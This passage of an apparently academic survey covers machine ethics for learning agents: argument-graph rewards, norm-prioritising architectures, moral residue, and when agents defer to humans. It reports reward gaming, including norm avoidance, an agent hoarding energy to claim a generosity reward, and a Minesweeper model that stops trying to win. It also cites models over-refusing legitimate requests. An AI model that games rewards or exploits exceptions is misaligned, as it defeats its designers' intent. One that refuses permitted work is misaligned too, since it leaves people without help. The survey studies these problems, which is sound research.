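Adding thresholds helps somewhat. With arguments against the agent at 10%, 20% and 30%, an agent with an excess of 27% faces two of them, and cutting its excess to 20% leaves only one. But cutting it to 21% still makes no difference. The number of thresholds also affects how much overconsumption counts, since each one adds an argument to the total. Chaput (2026), in *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés*, plans to give arguments in AJAR degrees of strength instead of accepting or rejecting them, which could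 make the reward smoother.

### Combining the values

Reducing several scores to a single number is called scalarisation. Chaput's chapter tests three methods:

- The *average* gives every value the same weight.
- The *minimum* uses only the lowest score, so that the agent works on whichever value it serves worst.
- The *weighted random* method draws one of the scores, with a probability proportional to its distance from 1, so low scores come up more often.

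The scores below for three of the values are invented. The last column gives the weighted random method's average reward over many draws.

| Behaviour | Supply | Affordability | Sustainability | Average | Minimum | Weighted random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The average favours Y and lets good scores on two values make up for a poor one on supply. The minimum favours Z. Suppose someone draws the supply graph so badly that no behaviour can score above 0.2 on it. Z is then impossible, and the minimum gives 0.2 for both X and Y. An agent that improves on affordability gets no extra reward, however long it trains.

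Chaput introduced the weighted random method to solve this problem, because it occasionally draws the other scores. But in the table, it gives a lower reward for Y than for X, even though Y is better on affordability and no worse on anything else. A score of 1 is never drawn, so raising affordability from 0.8 to 1 removes a high score from the draw and makes the 0.2 more likely to be drawn. An agent that maximises its expected reward would therefore learn to leave affordability at 0.8.

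All three methods give the agent a single number, so it cannot distinguish a conflict between values from mediocre performance on all of them. Chaput's later work therefore keeps a separate score for each value.

### What the scores measure

Chaput's chapter reports tests on a small grid of 20 households, 5 offices and a school, and a larger one of 80 households, 20 offices and a school. In some scenarios, all four values applied throughout. In others, the researchers started with affordability alone and added the other values one at a time, or started with all four and removed three. They ran each scenario ten times with two learning algorithms, and tried every combination of counting formula and aggregation method. The scores were above 0.9 in every case.

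This is good evidence that agents can learn from rewards of this kind, even when the set of values changes during training. But the score is the average reward at the end of the run, so it measures success by the standard the designers encoded. An agent would score just as well on a graph that misrepresented inclusiveness, if that graph was easy to satisfy.

Some of the formulas are easy to satisfy. One of the slightly higher-scoring ones is min(1, (1 + *p*) / (1 + *c*)), where *p* and *c* are the numbers of surviving arguments for and against an action. It gives the full reward whenever *p* is at least as large as *c*, so an agent can leave three objections unanswered and still get the full reward if three favourable arguments also survive. The same chapter tests judges that use logical rules instead of graphs, and their agents scored only about 0.5 on inclusiveness. Each system scored its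 own agents, though, so this doesn't show that the graphs represent inclusiveness better.

The chapter presents the work as a proof of concept and does not claim to have validated the values. To test them, designers could show people what the agents did, without the graphs or the rewards, and ask how fair or affordable the result was. If the ratings rose and fell with the scores, the graphs would have captured something of the values they are named after.

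### Putting norms before the reward

Alcaraz, who helped create AJAR, objects in the 2026 thesis that a single reward lets an agent trade compliance for success at its task. That may be acceptable for values, which people often balance against one another, but a norm such as a speed limit is supposed to be binding. Alcaraz therefore proposes an architecture called π-NoCCHIO, in which the agent learns separate estimates of the reward and the number of violations to expect from each action.

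The stakeholders' avatars, which Alcaraz adapts from the Jiminy architecture, argue about one norm at a time. The agent receives a violation signal of −1 if the norm applies, its argument survives, and the agent has not complied. Otherwise the signal is 0. When the agent acts, it selects lexicographically, first keeping the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picking the one with the highest expected reward among them.

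In Alcaraz's example, an autonomous taxi is about to pick up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Taxis may normally stop on the road, but this one may not because there is a parking space nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

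The selection rules out stopping and speeding, so the taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. A single reward that subtracted 30 points for each violation would make the taxi stop on the road, since stopping would still earn 70 points and parking would earn 60. A penalty above 40 points would prevent this, but a more valuable customer could outweigh that penalty too.

Alcaraz trained agents for two million steps on a ten-by-ten grid with roads, pavements, a speed limit and two waiting passengers. In the basic version, the trained agent committed no violations and scored 77 points, out of a possible 79 without violations. In a version with different rewards, it scored the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation. It also obeyed the speed limit when a simulated human operator withdrew an exception to that limit.

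These results are better evidence of compliance than AJAR's scores because Alcaraz counts violations separately from the reward. They still depend on the encoded norms and exceptions, and on a priority order that can be too rigid. Suppose the care-home robot has a norm against entering a room without knocking and waiting, but only a reward for reaching residents quickly. If Ines calls for help, it will knock and wait, because no reward can compensate for a violation. The designer could make helping her a norm too, but would then have to rank the two norms, as in a value-based framework. In the simplest version of π-NoCCHIO, all violations count equally, so an agent would commit one serious violation rather than two trivial ones.

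Alcaraz also offers a version that tolerates some expected violations. Suppose one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, and another has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. The strict agent chooses the first, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 chooses the second. Unless the designer weights the norms, the tolerant agent will accept the 0.2 whether it represents a one-in-five chance of parking badly or of knocking somebody down.

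### Avoiding a norm instead of meeting it

In the taxi experiments, Alcaraz found that an agent can earn the maximum reward without violating any norms and still defeat the purpose of one. The agent had learned to create a situation in which an exception applied. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so they would be allowed out for walks.

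This makes exceptions more dangerous in a learning agent than in a machine that only evaluates the situation it is given. A designer adds exceptions so that the encoding responds to context, but the agent can influence the context. Any exception that it can trigger by its own actions may become a way to avoid the norm, and counting violations will not reveal this because using an exception does not count as a violation.

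A designer who notices the behaviour can often use the graph to correct it. In an invented case from Chaput's chapter, an agent hoards energy at one step so it can give energy away at the next and earn a reward for generosity. The designer adds an argument that the agent has been hoarding, and this attacks the argument that it gave energy away. The record of accepted arguments also makes the pattern easier to spot than a list of rewards. Somebody still has to check that record, and the added argument corrects only hoarding.

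Alcaraz proposes a more general remedy, in which the agent also tracks whether it was responsible for the exception. If it was, failing to comply with the norm counts against it, but less than a violation does. One variant makes an allowance for agents that trigger an exception while pursuing another legitimate goal, and it behaved as intended in all six small test cases. However, the designer has to specify which goals are legitimate. Responsibility is also harder to assign when several agents create exceptions for one another, and Alcaraz leaves this problem open.

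### What a justified choice leaves owing

Even an agent that makes the right choice for the right reasons may have something left to do. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that moral conflicts are often more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. When two beliefs conflict and one turns out to be false, we have no reason to hold on to it. But acting on one of two conflicting desires doesn't show that anything was wrong with the other, which may survive as regret for what we missed. In the same way, he thought, a person can act for the best and still be right to think that she has failed to do something she ought to have done.

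The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that moral dilemmas do not show that a person's principles are inconsistent. In her view, principles are consistent if someone could obey them all in some possible circumstances. "Keep your promises" is consistent in this sense, even though bad luck can make two promises clash. Marcus added that we should arrange our lives and institutions to make such clashes rare, and that the guilt we feel after a clash helps motivate us to do so.

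Moral residue is what is still owed or regretted after a justified choice. Critics reply that feeling bad doesn't prove that a duty remains, since a parent may regret the pain of a necessary injection without having wronged the child. This is a fair objection to arguments from guilt alone, but it has less force where one person owes another something. Hal may have been right to take Carla's insulin and still owe her a replacement. A machine doesn't need to feel regret, but people may reasonably expect it to explain its choice, apologise or put things right.

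AJAR loses this residue when it computes the grounded extension. Suppose an assistant that manages Nora's diary books Ana and Ben for the same hour, then cancels Ben's appointment because Ana's is more urgent. "It let Ben down" counts against the assistant, but "Ana's need was more urgent" defeats that argument. "It kept the appointment with Ana" survives, so the simple ratio gives 1. An assistant that had never double-booked would also score 1. The reward gives the assistant no reason to apologise to Ben or, as Marcus would want, to stop making appointments that clash.

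A value-based framework sometimes retains more. For example, the claim about Carla's property stayed in the extension even for an audience that put life first. But when arguments for rival actions attack each other, the extension excludes the losing argument.

### Keeping the arguments that lost

The simplest repair is to record defeated arguments. AJAR already logs whether each argument was in the grounded extension, according to its code documentation (EthicsAI's *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*). The log is for later analysis and does not affect the reward. It has the same entry for an argument that never applied as for one that applied but was defeated. A separate entry for defeated arguments would be easy to add, and an auditor could then see that the assistant had let Ben down.

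However, the record would include too much, because arguments lose for different reasons. If Ben had already cancelled, the argument that the assistant let him down would also lose, but the assistant would owe him nothing. The kinds of attack in ASPIC+ help separate these cases. An argument that loses to an undermining or undercutting attack usually had no force in this case, whereas one that loses a direct conflict because its value ranks lower may still have some. AJAR has only one kind of attack, so a designer would have to label each attack as a refutation or a stronger competing reason.

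When a reason is outweighed, someone is not always owed something as a result. If Nora skips a pleasant party to comfort a friend, she loses an evening's pleasure but owes nobody an apology, unless she had promised the host to come. The record therefore also needs to show who, if anyone, had a claim. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues' framework comes closer because each of its arguments typically belongs to a particular person. When Alex's privacy outweighs Bea's autonomy, the program could at least identify Bea as the person who lost.

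A designer might also subtract a small amount from the reward for each outweighed claim, which would give the assistant a reason to avoid double-booking. But if the deduction is larger than the difference in reward between the right action and the next best, the agent will learn to do the wrong thing to avoid it. Even a small deduction could teach the care-home robot to stay away from residents who are likely to fall, since it loses no reward for infringing their privacy if it never finds them.

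### Deriving duties of reparation

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises when someone has broken another duty. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example from driving. Drivers should keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front.

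The article describes a series of methods for teaching such duties to learning agents. An early one, the restraining bolt, gives the agent an extra reward whenever it satisfies a rule. This works badly for conditional rules such as "If you have broken something, replace it." An agent that has broken nothing logically satisfies this rule, so it could collect the reward indefinitely by doing nothing and neglect its task. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore punish violations instead. In their latest version, designers rank the norms, and an algorithm calculates how large each punishment must be for an optimal agent to put the higher-ranked norms first.

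They tested it in a simple grid world. The agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. It crossed a dangerous area once, because otherwise it could not have reached the market. Later, it could have collected more resources by crossing another, but it took the safe path. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler have since adapted the earlier, unranked version of the method to deep learning so that it can handle larger environments (*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, 2026).

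Punishment also suits reparation better than reward does. A robot that earned a point for every apology, and lost nothing for entering without knocking, would skip knocking so that it could apologise. If it instead loses a point for entering without knocking and another for failing to apologise afterwards, its best option is to knock.

But moral residue follows *justified* choices, and these may not count as violations. Suppose the robot enters without knocking because Ines has fallen, and the designer has made emergencies an exception to the norm. The duty to apologise can depend either on a violation or simply on what the robot did:

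| What the robot does | Apology owed after a violation | Apology owed after any entry without knocking |
|---|---|---|
| Enters without a good reason and apologises | −1 | −1 |
| Enters without a good reason and says nothing | −2 | −2 |
| Enters in an emergency and apologises | 0 | 0 |
| Enters in an emergency and says nothing | 0 | −1 |

Only the last column gives the robot a reason to explain itself to Ines after an emergency. The columns differ because there are two ways to understand a norm that gives way, both of which Alcaraz discusses. On one reading, the emergency created an exception, so the norm was not in force and the robot did not violate it. On the other, the norm was still in force and the robot violated it for a good reason. Alcaraz doubts that a program can tell which reading is right without more expert knowledge. The second reading would preserve the residue in Hal's case,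 but it would be wrong for Nora's stolen book, since she owes Sam no apology for keeping it from him.

Making the duty depend on the action avoids this problem, and argumentation frameworks can represent such a duty. Once Hal has taken the insulin, "Hal took Carla's insulin" becomes a fact in a new graph, where it supports an argument for replacing the insulin. The program has to store this fact, because Hal may not have to replace the insulin until weeks later. AJAR's judges receive little more than the latest action and its consequences, though Chaput's chapter suggests giving them a longer history.

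This would work well for debts that a designer can specify in advance, such as replacing a vial or telling a resident who entered her room, but less well where the right response depends on the person. Ines might want an apology, a promise that it will not happen again, or never to hear about it again. Carla might prefer that Hal keep his money and check on her next time she is ill. She could also let him off altogether, but that decision has to come from her and not from the graph.

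## Detecting hard cases and asking a person

Carla can let Hal off only if somebody asks her. A machine facing a hard moral question can also ask a person to decide, which is called deferral. This could recover much of what an encoding leaves out, because people can consider things that nobody wrote down. But the machine must first detect that a case is hard, using only its encoding and its sensors.

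### Thresholds and dilemmas

Chaput and colleagues designed their learning method, QSOM-MORL, around this step. Its rewards come from AJAR's argument graphs, but it keeps a separate score for each value. After training, the agent makes each decision as follows:

1. *It measures satisfaction.* For each action and each value, the agent divides the reward it expects by the reward it would expect if the action always earned the maximum. The ratio lies between 0 and 1.
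2. *It applies the user's thresholds.* An action is acceptable if its ratio reaches the threshold for every value. If there are acceptable actions, the agent takes the one with the highest total and asks nobody.
3. *It declares a dilemma.* If no action is acceptable, the agent looks for an earlier answer that covers the situation.
4. *It asks.* If there is no such answer, the user picks an action and marks a range for each of the agent's readings, such as the hour or the charge in the battery. The agent repeats that action in any later dilemma whose readings all fall within the ranges.

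Chaput's thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* explains why the first step needs a ratio. Expected rewards grow during training, so a total of 6 is good after 5,000 steps, when a perfect action would have about 7, but mediocre after 10,000, when one would have about 11.

Chaput first tried a definition without thresholds, under which a situation is a dilemma unless one action is at least as good as all the others for every value. A choice between an action that scores 0.9 on all four values and one that scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the rest would then be a dilemma. In early experiments, every situation counted as a dilemma.

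Suppose Nora's heating system serves sustainability and comfort, and she sets thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5. It has two actions to choose from:

| Action | Sustainability | Comfort | Meets (0.8, 0.5)? | Meets (0.6, 0.6)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat one room | 0.85 | 0.4 | No, comfort is too low | No, comfort is too low |
| Heat the whole flat gently | 0.6 | 0.6 | No, sustainability is too low | Yes |

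Neither action meets the first pair of thresholds, so the system declares a dilemma. But users may enter several sets of thresholds joined by "or". If Nora adds (0.6, 0.6), heating the whole flat passes and the system goes ahead without asking her. She could instead have lowered her sustainability threshold to 0.6, but that would also have allowed an action scoring (0.6, 0.5), which neither of her pairs allows.

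The two values conflict as much as they did before. A dilemma in this sense means that the options fall short of what the user demands, not that the choice between them is hard. If two actions both meet those demands, the agent picks the one with the higher total, even if Nora would consider them on a par.

### Forty-two requests in 10,000 steps

Chaput and colleagues tested the method with one of themselves as the user. The agent asked for a decision 42 times in 10,000 steps, mostly within the first 50. For each request, the program cut the options from 45 to about four by removing near-duplicates and actions that another action matched or beat on every value.

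The thesis chapter also reports 42 requests and adds that all 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas, probably because the thresholds were too high. The whole reduction in requests therefore came from reusing answers, each of which settled 238 steps on average. The first answer covered only the opening step, whose readings were unrealistic, but the second covered about 400 dilemmas and the third about 800.

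These figures show how quickly the requests stopped, but not whether the user would have made the same choice in the other 9,958 steps. For example, a user who marked the full range of every reading would have received only one request. A better test would be to interrupt the agent at random when it is about to reuse an answer, ask the user again, and count how often the new choice differs.

Thresholds are hard to set. If they are too high, the agent keeps asking, and if they are too low, it settles cases the user would have wanted to see. The chapter recommends erring on the high side. But the agent may be unable to meet some thresholds. When Chaput and colleagues ran the trained agents with 20 random sets of priorities, the average sustainability score stayed around 0.2, so a user who demanded 0.8 would probably have found nothing acceptable. Telling users what the agent can achieve would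 spare them pointless requests, though the chapter warns that they may then lower their expectations to what the machine can do.

### A value nobody encoded

The thresholds can reveal a conflict only between values the designer has encoded. Suppose the care-home robot has thresholds of 0.8 for health and for privacy, and could report Ines's fall to her doctor over a secure line. The action scores 0.9 for health and 0.85 for privacy, so the robot makes the call. But yesterday it promised Ines that she could tell the doctor herself. Its encoding contains nothing about promises, so breaking this one lowers neither score and the robot detects no dilemma.

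Leaving out a value also makes requests rarer. Each missing value removes a threshold that actions must meet, so at least as many actions from the same list are acceptable. A robot with a single encoded value might hardly ever ask a person. A low number of requests is therefore no evidence that an encoding is good, and may be a sign that it is poor.

When the system asks a person about something else, that person may notice the omission. If the robot asks about Ines's fall because the line is not secure, a nurse may remember the promise. But she can't easily pass on what she knows, because the ranges she marks can refer only to the robot's readings. Nora has the same problem if she chooses to heat the whole flat because a friend's baby is staying the night. She can mark the hour and the temperature but not the baby's presence, so the system will heat the whole flat on similar nights when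 she is alone.

### Other reasons to ask

A designer can use other signs that a case is hard, and they catch different parts of the remainder:

| Reason to ask | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Some arguments are undecided | Unranked values and ties between entered arguments | Missing arguments, and open questions that a one-way attack has settled |
| Extensions recommend different actions | The same problems, when they affect the choice | The same omissions |
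| Language models disagree | Considerations the designer left out, and disputed uses of words such as "dignity" | Errors and omissions that the models share |
| The input is unfamiliar | Unlisted exceptions and new kinds of situation | Differences that the sensors don't record |
| The stakes are high | Any kind of error, where it would do the most damage | Harms to which the encoding gives no weight |
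| A person objects | Missing values, false facts and unlisted exceptions | Harm to people who are absent, unaware or afraid to speak |

An argument is undecided if the grounded extension neither contains it nor attacks it. Asking a person whenever an argument is undecided would produce needless requests. Suppose "the new pill caused the fall" and "low blood pressure caused the fall" attack each other, and both attack "it was a harmless slip", which attacks "tell the doctor". The grounded extension is empty, so all four arguments are undecided. But the two preferred extensions, one for each cause, both contain "tell the doctor". The robot should therefore compare the recommended actions in the preferred extensions, and ask only if they differ or if some extension contains none.

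Disagreement between language models can reveal considerations that are missing from the graph. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, and the models were unanimous on 79. On the other 21, many of which philosophers also dispute, an average of 5.4 out of 10 pairs of models agreed, or 6.7 when the models reasoned before answering. A robot that asked a person whenever the models disagreed would have asked about roughly a fifth of the scenarios, though Madur chose the scenarios partly for their difficulty.

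Agreement between models is less informative. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral questions to people and to models. Pairs of leading models gave the same answer 91% of the time, compared with 88% for pairs of people. Both people and models also chose the principles behind some of their judgements, such as harm or promise-keeping. For everyday wrongs, the overlap between two sets of principles (the number they share divided by the number in either) averaged 0.69 for two leading models, 0.42 for two people, and 0.35 for a person and a model. The last figure is not alarming by itself, because people also differ a good deal from one another in the principles they choose. But the models chose much more similar principles than people did, so a panel of models may agree on an answer while all overlooking the same consideration.

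A designer can also present the same case to the same model in several ways and see whether the verdict changes. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), verdicts shift when a dilemma is told from another person's point of view, or when the model has to explain itself before giving a verdict instead of after. These shifts occur mainly in borderline cases, so checking for them is an easy way to find cases that a person should review.

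Unfamiliar inputs can reveal an exception that nobody listed, such as the wedding on the lawn, but only if a sensor registers the guests. The machine also needs a way to measure how similar two situations are, and the size of a difference doesn't show how much it matters morally. Chaput points out that a user probably won't care about a change from 2:00 to 2:01 but might care about a drop in comfort from 50% to 49%. Chaput tried a program that grouped dilemmas by distance, but it treated nearly every dilemma as new, so in QSOM-MORL users do the grouping.

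High stakes are a reason to ask a person even when the machine has an answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the best rule is to defer when the machine's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking, rather than wherever the machine is least certain. Early deferral is more valuable when mistakes can't be undone. A machine can estimate losses only for harms it represents, but a designer can add crude warning signs that need no theory of value, such as "this cannot be undone" or "this affects somebody who is not present".

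A person's objection doesn't depend on what has been encoded. When the robot says it is about to call the doctor, Ines can answer "But you promised", and the robot can stop even though it has no concept of a promise. This works only if the robot announces what it will do and gives her time to reply, and if she is conscious and willing to contradict it. Hal could not have relied on Carla to object, because she was out.

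### What language models do when they may decline

A designer could instead let a language model judge when to defer to a person. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this judgement depends heavily on the model and on how the question is asked, though these studies all predate the models released in the autumn of 2026.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked people and models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and allowed them to flip a coin instead. People often chose the coin, while the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models became indecisive more often, but over 60% of their indecisive answers were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they still chose a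 patient in over 75% of the cases where the person had not.

Models in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) did almost the opposite. They predicted which group a person would want a self-driving car to save, and were then asked whether to act on the prediction or hand the decision to a human. Six models handed over between 68% and 100% of these dilemmas. The format may explain the difference, since these models were asked separately about handing over the decision, while a coin flip still decides who gets the kidney. Caution was reasonable here because no model predicted more than about 71% of the choices correctly, but a model that hands over nearly every case doesn't help tell hard cases from easy ones.

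Other work finds that models tend to answer rather than abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, now old, on over 35,000 questions without a definite answer, including some moral dilemmas. Training models to reason made them 24% less likely, on average, to recognise such questions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models almost never declined to answer questions about people of different backgrounds, and the highest rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 9.4%. One small older model, Gemma 2 9B, declined 99% of one type of question when the wording stated a person's identity, but only 1.5% when a hard puzzle concealed it. It apparently reacted to the wording rather than the moral difficulty.

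Declining also differs from deferring, because nobody takes over the decision. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refused 75% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Those refusals leave the people subject to such rules without help. A care robot that refused to answer Ines's hard questions would leave her in the same position.

### While the machine waits

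For a dilemma that arises at three in the morning, Chaput's chapter suggests that the agent follow a default, such as a random action or the one with the highest average score, and keep a list of unsettled dilemmas for the user to review later. This is sensible for heating, but for some decisions a later review may be too late. Choosing by the average also brings back the scalarisation that separate scores were meant to avoid.

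When Ines is on the floor, waiting protects her privacy but puts her health at risk, so the robot needs a default that keeps both options open. It could stay with her, ask whether she is hurt, and fetch the carer on duty without contacting the doctor or her son. If nobody answers within a few minutes, it needs a second default, and to choose one the designer has to rank health and privacy after all, at least for emergencies.

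Rewarding a machine for stopping safely can teach it to stop too often. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes models that play Minesweeper, a game in which one wrong move ends the attempt. A model that earned half the full reward for avoiding mines without finishing won 77% of its games and hit a mine in 6%, compared with 67% and 17% for a model that earned nothing for this. But with a standard training method, the same partial reward produced a model that never tried to win. A robot rewarded for asking could similarly learn to ask about everything. According to the paper, a suitable fallback can also be hard to specify and may differ greatly between fields.

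### How often to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give a simple rule for when a machine should ask a person. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is right, *w* the loss from a wrong action, and *c* the loss from asking. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*w*, so the machine should ask when *c* is smaller than that, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*. If the loss from a mistake is four times the loss from asking, the machine should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

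This assumes that the person is always right. If a nurse would be wrong in 20% of such cases, the comparison in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* implies that the machine should ask only if (1 − *p*)*w* is greater than 0.2*w* + *c*, which lowers the limit on *p* from 75% to 55%.

Models do not follow such a rule unprompted. Across four ordinary tasks, including loan approval and content moderation, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models became as likely to act as to ask. These thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. The models also overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the model-task combinations. Training one model to work through the costs made its decisions almost perfect, but only when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model produced its own, and about 84% of its decisions were correct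 on the two tasks tested. For moral questions, usually nobody can supply the figure, and it is often unclear what being right would mean beyond matching a particular person's choice.

People will tolerate only so many requests, so ideally the machine would learn from the answers and ask less. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, any algorithm either constantly asks a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a disaster eventually. But they also prove that the rate of requests can safely fall towards zero when the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that a program could learn if mistakes were harmless. If McDowell is right that nobody can codify a moral outlook, it is doubtful that moral judgement belongs to such a class.

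*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to machines that must also do their job well. The machine asks for help when a situation is far from any it has met, and its average performance approaches the mentor's. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. With *n* readings, the guaranteed limit on the total shortfall over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The agents in QSOM-MORL have 11 readings, which makes the power 23/24. The limit on the average shortfall then shrinks as *T* to the power −1/24, so halving it takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many steps. This is a worst case, and real machines may learn much faster, but the proof doesn't show that they will.

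### How far one answer should reach

The easiest way to reduce requests is to apply each answer to more cases, as QSOM-MORL does. But QSOM-MORL stores the chosen action without the reason for it. If the nurse has the robot call the doctor because Ines hit her head, the robot may call the doctor again next week when she has only slid off a chair. The definition of a range also allows two ranges with different actions to overlap.

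Chaput's chapter suggests storing a formula, such as "choose the action that maximises well-being", which would still apply if the available actions changed. A designer could also enter the nurse's reason as an argument that other arguments in the framework can attack. That takes more of her time, and she may not be able to state the reason. An easier precaution is to apply her answer only to the present case and ask a separate question about later ones, such as "Should I do this every time?"

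Answers should also expire. Dickerson and colleagues cite several studies in which people hesitated over kidney dilemmas or changed their choices. According to the chapter, users may want to revise a range or an action once they learn something new, and this would be technically simple. But they will do so only if they know which of their old answers the machine is still using, so the machine should show them those answers.

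### How well people judge when asked

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which most participants said that an AI system might help to allocate kidneys but that a person should make the final decision. Whether giving a person the final decision improves it depends on how that person uses what the system shows them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) collects evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. In a 1999 study, flight crews followed automated advice they would not have come up with themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. A 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system gave them a wrong answer. By contrast, judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first but later drifted back. *Design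 Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on older automation research to describe a similar trade-off between trusting the machine too much and doing everything oneself.

Help from the machine does not easily solve this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgments with an AI system that was usually but not always right, and concludes that helping them effectively is hard. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a correct answer, so researchers could count the errors. In a moral dilemma, a nurse who relies on the robot's suggestion may never find out that she was wrong.

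Automation bias also makes people less likely to notice values that were never encoded. The screen in Chaput's prototype compares actions by their settings and their scores on the encoded values. A person who relies on those scores will consider only the encoded values and overlook what was left out. The robot could instead describe the situation, ask the nurse what she would do, and only then show its scores. It could also let her object without naming a value, as Bea might.

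Overseers' working conditions matter as much as the design of the screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers know they may override the machine, see cases where it is wrong during training, and not suffer in their careers for overriding it. A nurse with 40 seconds for each request and a manager who counts her overrides will mostly press "agree". Even a careful nurse may not be the right person to ask, because the promise was made to Ines, who can say whether it still matters to her.

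## Adding learned judgement

When a nurse tells the robot to call the doctor, she settles one case. If she also explains why, a program could apply her reason to cases she never sees. Some designs store such lessons as rules or precedents that anyone can read. Others store them in a language model, which can recognise many more considerations but makes it hard to tell which ones led to a decision.

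### A theory of reasons that grows by correction

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses Horty's default rules to restrict what a learning agent may do. The agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto a square of the bridge where somebody is standing, it pushes that person in.

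Suppose the agent already has two rules. If someone is on the bridge, it should wait, and if someone is drowning, it should rescue them. Now one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge on the way to them. Before each move, the program works as follows:

1. *It reads the morally relevant facts.* The simulation labels the situation "person on the bridge" and "person drowning".
2. *It looks for conflicts.* No next move counts both as waiting and as starting the rescue, so the two duties conflict.
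3. *It finds the stable scenarios.* Nothing ranks the rules, so there are two, one for each duty. The program picks one at random, in this case waiting.
4. *It restricts the moves.* It blocks the step onto the bridge, and the agent chooses among the remaining moves. Engineers call such a filter a shield.

A moral judge, either a human or another program, then objects that the agent should have rescued the person because they were drowning. If the agent has no rule linking that reason to that duty, it adds one. It then ranks the rule above every rule in the scenario it acted on. Here the rule already exists, so only the ranking changes. Next time there is only one stable scenario, and the agent goes to rescue the person.

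This is an economical way to learn. The agent can start with no rules at all, and one objection settles every later conflict between the same two rules. An auditor can read the new ranking and the reason for it. But the judge usually knows more than a correction can pass on:

- *New kinds of fact.* The judge's reason has to be one of the labels the simulation provides. If it has no label for promises, the judge can't tell the agent that a promise mattered.
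- *Exclusions.* Every rule leads from a fact to an action. A correction can add a stronger reason but can't cancel an existing one, as the case of Nora's stolen book required.
- *Combinations.* Every rule has a single fact as its premise, so a fall and a new sleeping pill can't act together unless the designer gives the pair its own label.
- *Limits on the ranking.* Rescue now comes before waiting in every such conflict, even if the person on the bridge is a small child and the one in the water can still swim.

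Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, but it could cause serious harm here. Suppose a second judge objects that the agent should have waited. The program would then rank waiting above rescue and rescue above waiting. By Horty's definitions, each rule would defeat the other and neither duty would bind. The shield would allow every move, so the agent would be free to push one person in and leave the other to drown. A program should therefore check each correction for contradictions before storing the new ranking.

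### Forty-four people pushed off the bridge

Dargasz (2025) built and tested such an agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Separate neural networks learned to deliver packages, to rescue people, and to predict which moves would push somebody in. The judge was a program that taught the agent to put rescue first. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent on a single reward that combined delivery with both moral duties.

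In 1,000 test runs, the reason-based agent delivered every package. Someone fell into the water in 631 runs, and the agent rescued them each time. In each of the 44 runs where the duties conflicted, it pushed a person off the bridge. The rival also delivered every package, made 874 rescues, and pushed nobody.

The rival did better because it had learned how long people in this simulation take to drown, so it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people fall in, and went there early. Dargasz objects that such knowledge is specific to the simulation. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot, the rival made only 61 rescues in the 791 runs where somebody needed one. The reason-based agent also did badly, with 99 rescues in 396 such runs, until Dargasz retrained its rescue network. The reason-based agent's advantage was that its rules and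 other networks could stay as they were, whereas the rival needed complete retraining.

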